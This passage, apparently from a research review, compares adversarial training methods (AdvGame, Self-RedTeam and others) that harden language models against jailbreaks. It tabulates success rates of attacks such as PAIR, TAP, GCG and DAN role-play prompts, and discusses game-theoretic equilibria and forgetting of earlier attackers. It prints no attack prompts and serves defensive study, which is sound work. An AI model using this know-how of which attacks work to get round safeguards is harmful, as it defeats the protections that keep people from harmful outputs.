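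In their method, AdvGame, the attacker instead tries to make the defender misjudge whether a request is harmful. The attacker gains when the defender complies with a harmful request or responds to a harmless one with safe but evasive information instead of an answer. Gibberish achieves neither outcome. Robey and colleagues abandoned the zero-sum game for a different reason: maximising the training loss might not cause an error.

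Paulus and colleagues also use separate models and ask a judge to compare pairs of answers instead of scoring each one. They say that language models are better at such comparisons, and that individual scores are easier to exploit. The following table compares success rates against Qwen2.5-7B, with lower numbers better for the defender:

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
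| **HarmBench, fixed prompts** | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| **WildJailbreak, fixed prompts** | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| **PAIR, adaptive** | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| **TAP, adaptive** | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| **GCG, adaptive** | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

AdvGame trains against natural-language attacks, and it did slightly worse than Self-RedTeam against GCG, an attack that often produces unreadable text. The results on Llama 3.1-8B were also mixed. Attacks succeeded less often against AdvGame on most tests, but the DAN role-playing prompts succeeded 42.0% of the time, compared with 32.3% for Self-RedTeam. The share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%.

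The change of objective may account for only part of AdvGame's advantage. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 22.3% of the time against a version of AdvGame that scores answers individually and uses a training algorithm closer to Self-RedTeam's. The rate was 41.1% for Self-RedTeam and 8.5% for the full AdvGame method. The modified version has both separate models and objectives that are not exact opposites, so the comparison can't show which of the two helped.

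Paulus and colleagues prove that their game has a unique equilibrium if each player can choose the probability of every possible text independently. Each player also incurs a penalty for departing from its original model. The defender's equilibrium probability for an answer is proportional to

(its probability under the original model) × exp(R/β),

where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With their value of β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 22,000. But no answer's probability falls to zero if the original model could give it, so even at this equilibrium unsafe answers would only be rare.

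The proof doesn't cover the networks trained in the paper, because the objective is concave in the probabilities but not necessarily in the weights. The proof also lets the defender's policy depend on the original request, although the actual defender sees only the rewritten prompt. The paper reports smoother training curves and better results against adaptive attacks, but neither shows that the two models reached the equilibrium.

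### Fixed attackers, adapting attackers and past attackers

All three studies compared an attacker that learns during training with fixed attacks or a frozen attacker. The table gives the success rates of adversarial WildJailbreak prompts against the trained defenders:

| Study | Fixed attacks or attacker | Adapting attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Liu and colleagues** | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| **Wen and colleagues** | 12.7% | 19.8% |
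| **Paulus and colleagues** | 16.6% | 8.5% |

The studies used different judges and models, so figures can be compared only within a row. Wen and colleagues' defender resisted more attacks when they froze the attacker, but it answered only 81.2% of harmless requests on a separate test, compared with 94.5% in the full game. Training against an adapting attacker improved the balance between safety and helpfulness without making the defender more resistant to attack. Wen and colleagues' frozen attacker had already learned from examples of 20 attack strategies, whereas Paulus and colleagues' fixed attacker had learned only to produce correctly formatted prompts, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which trains language-model agents that use tools, also includes a baseline with a fixed attacker.

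Even when the attacker adapts, a defender that trains only against its latest version can forget how to resist earlier ones. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025) trains an agent against all previous versions of the attacker, with the stated aim of preventing cyclic learning. The agent was significantly less vulnerable than the original model and completed more tasks. But the original model had no adversarial training, so this comparison can't show whether including the earlier attackers helped. A direct test would train two defenders for the same amount of time, one against only the latest attacker and one against all versions, and then train new attackers against each.

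Paulus and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They generated training prompts and answers with running averages of the attacker's and defender's weights. When they used the latest weights instead, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. This evidence is indirect because averaging produces a single smoothed attacker rather than a population of distinct ones, and because they averaged the defender's weights too.

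The Go experiments come closer to training on past attacks, because the program's training data still included games from every earlier round. Tseng and colleagues think this is why the program kept beating old adversaries. Keeping those games did not protect it against new adversaries, so training against a population of past attackers may prevent forgetting without protecting against attacks that none of them has found.
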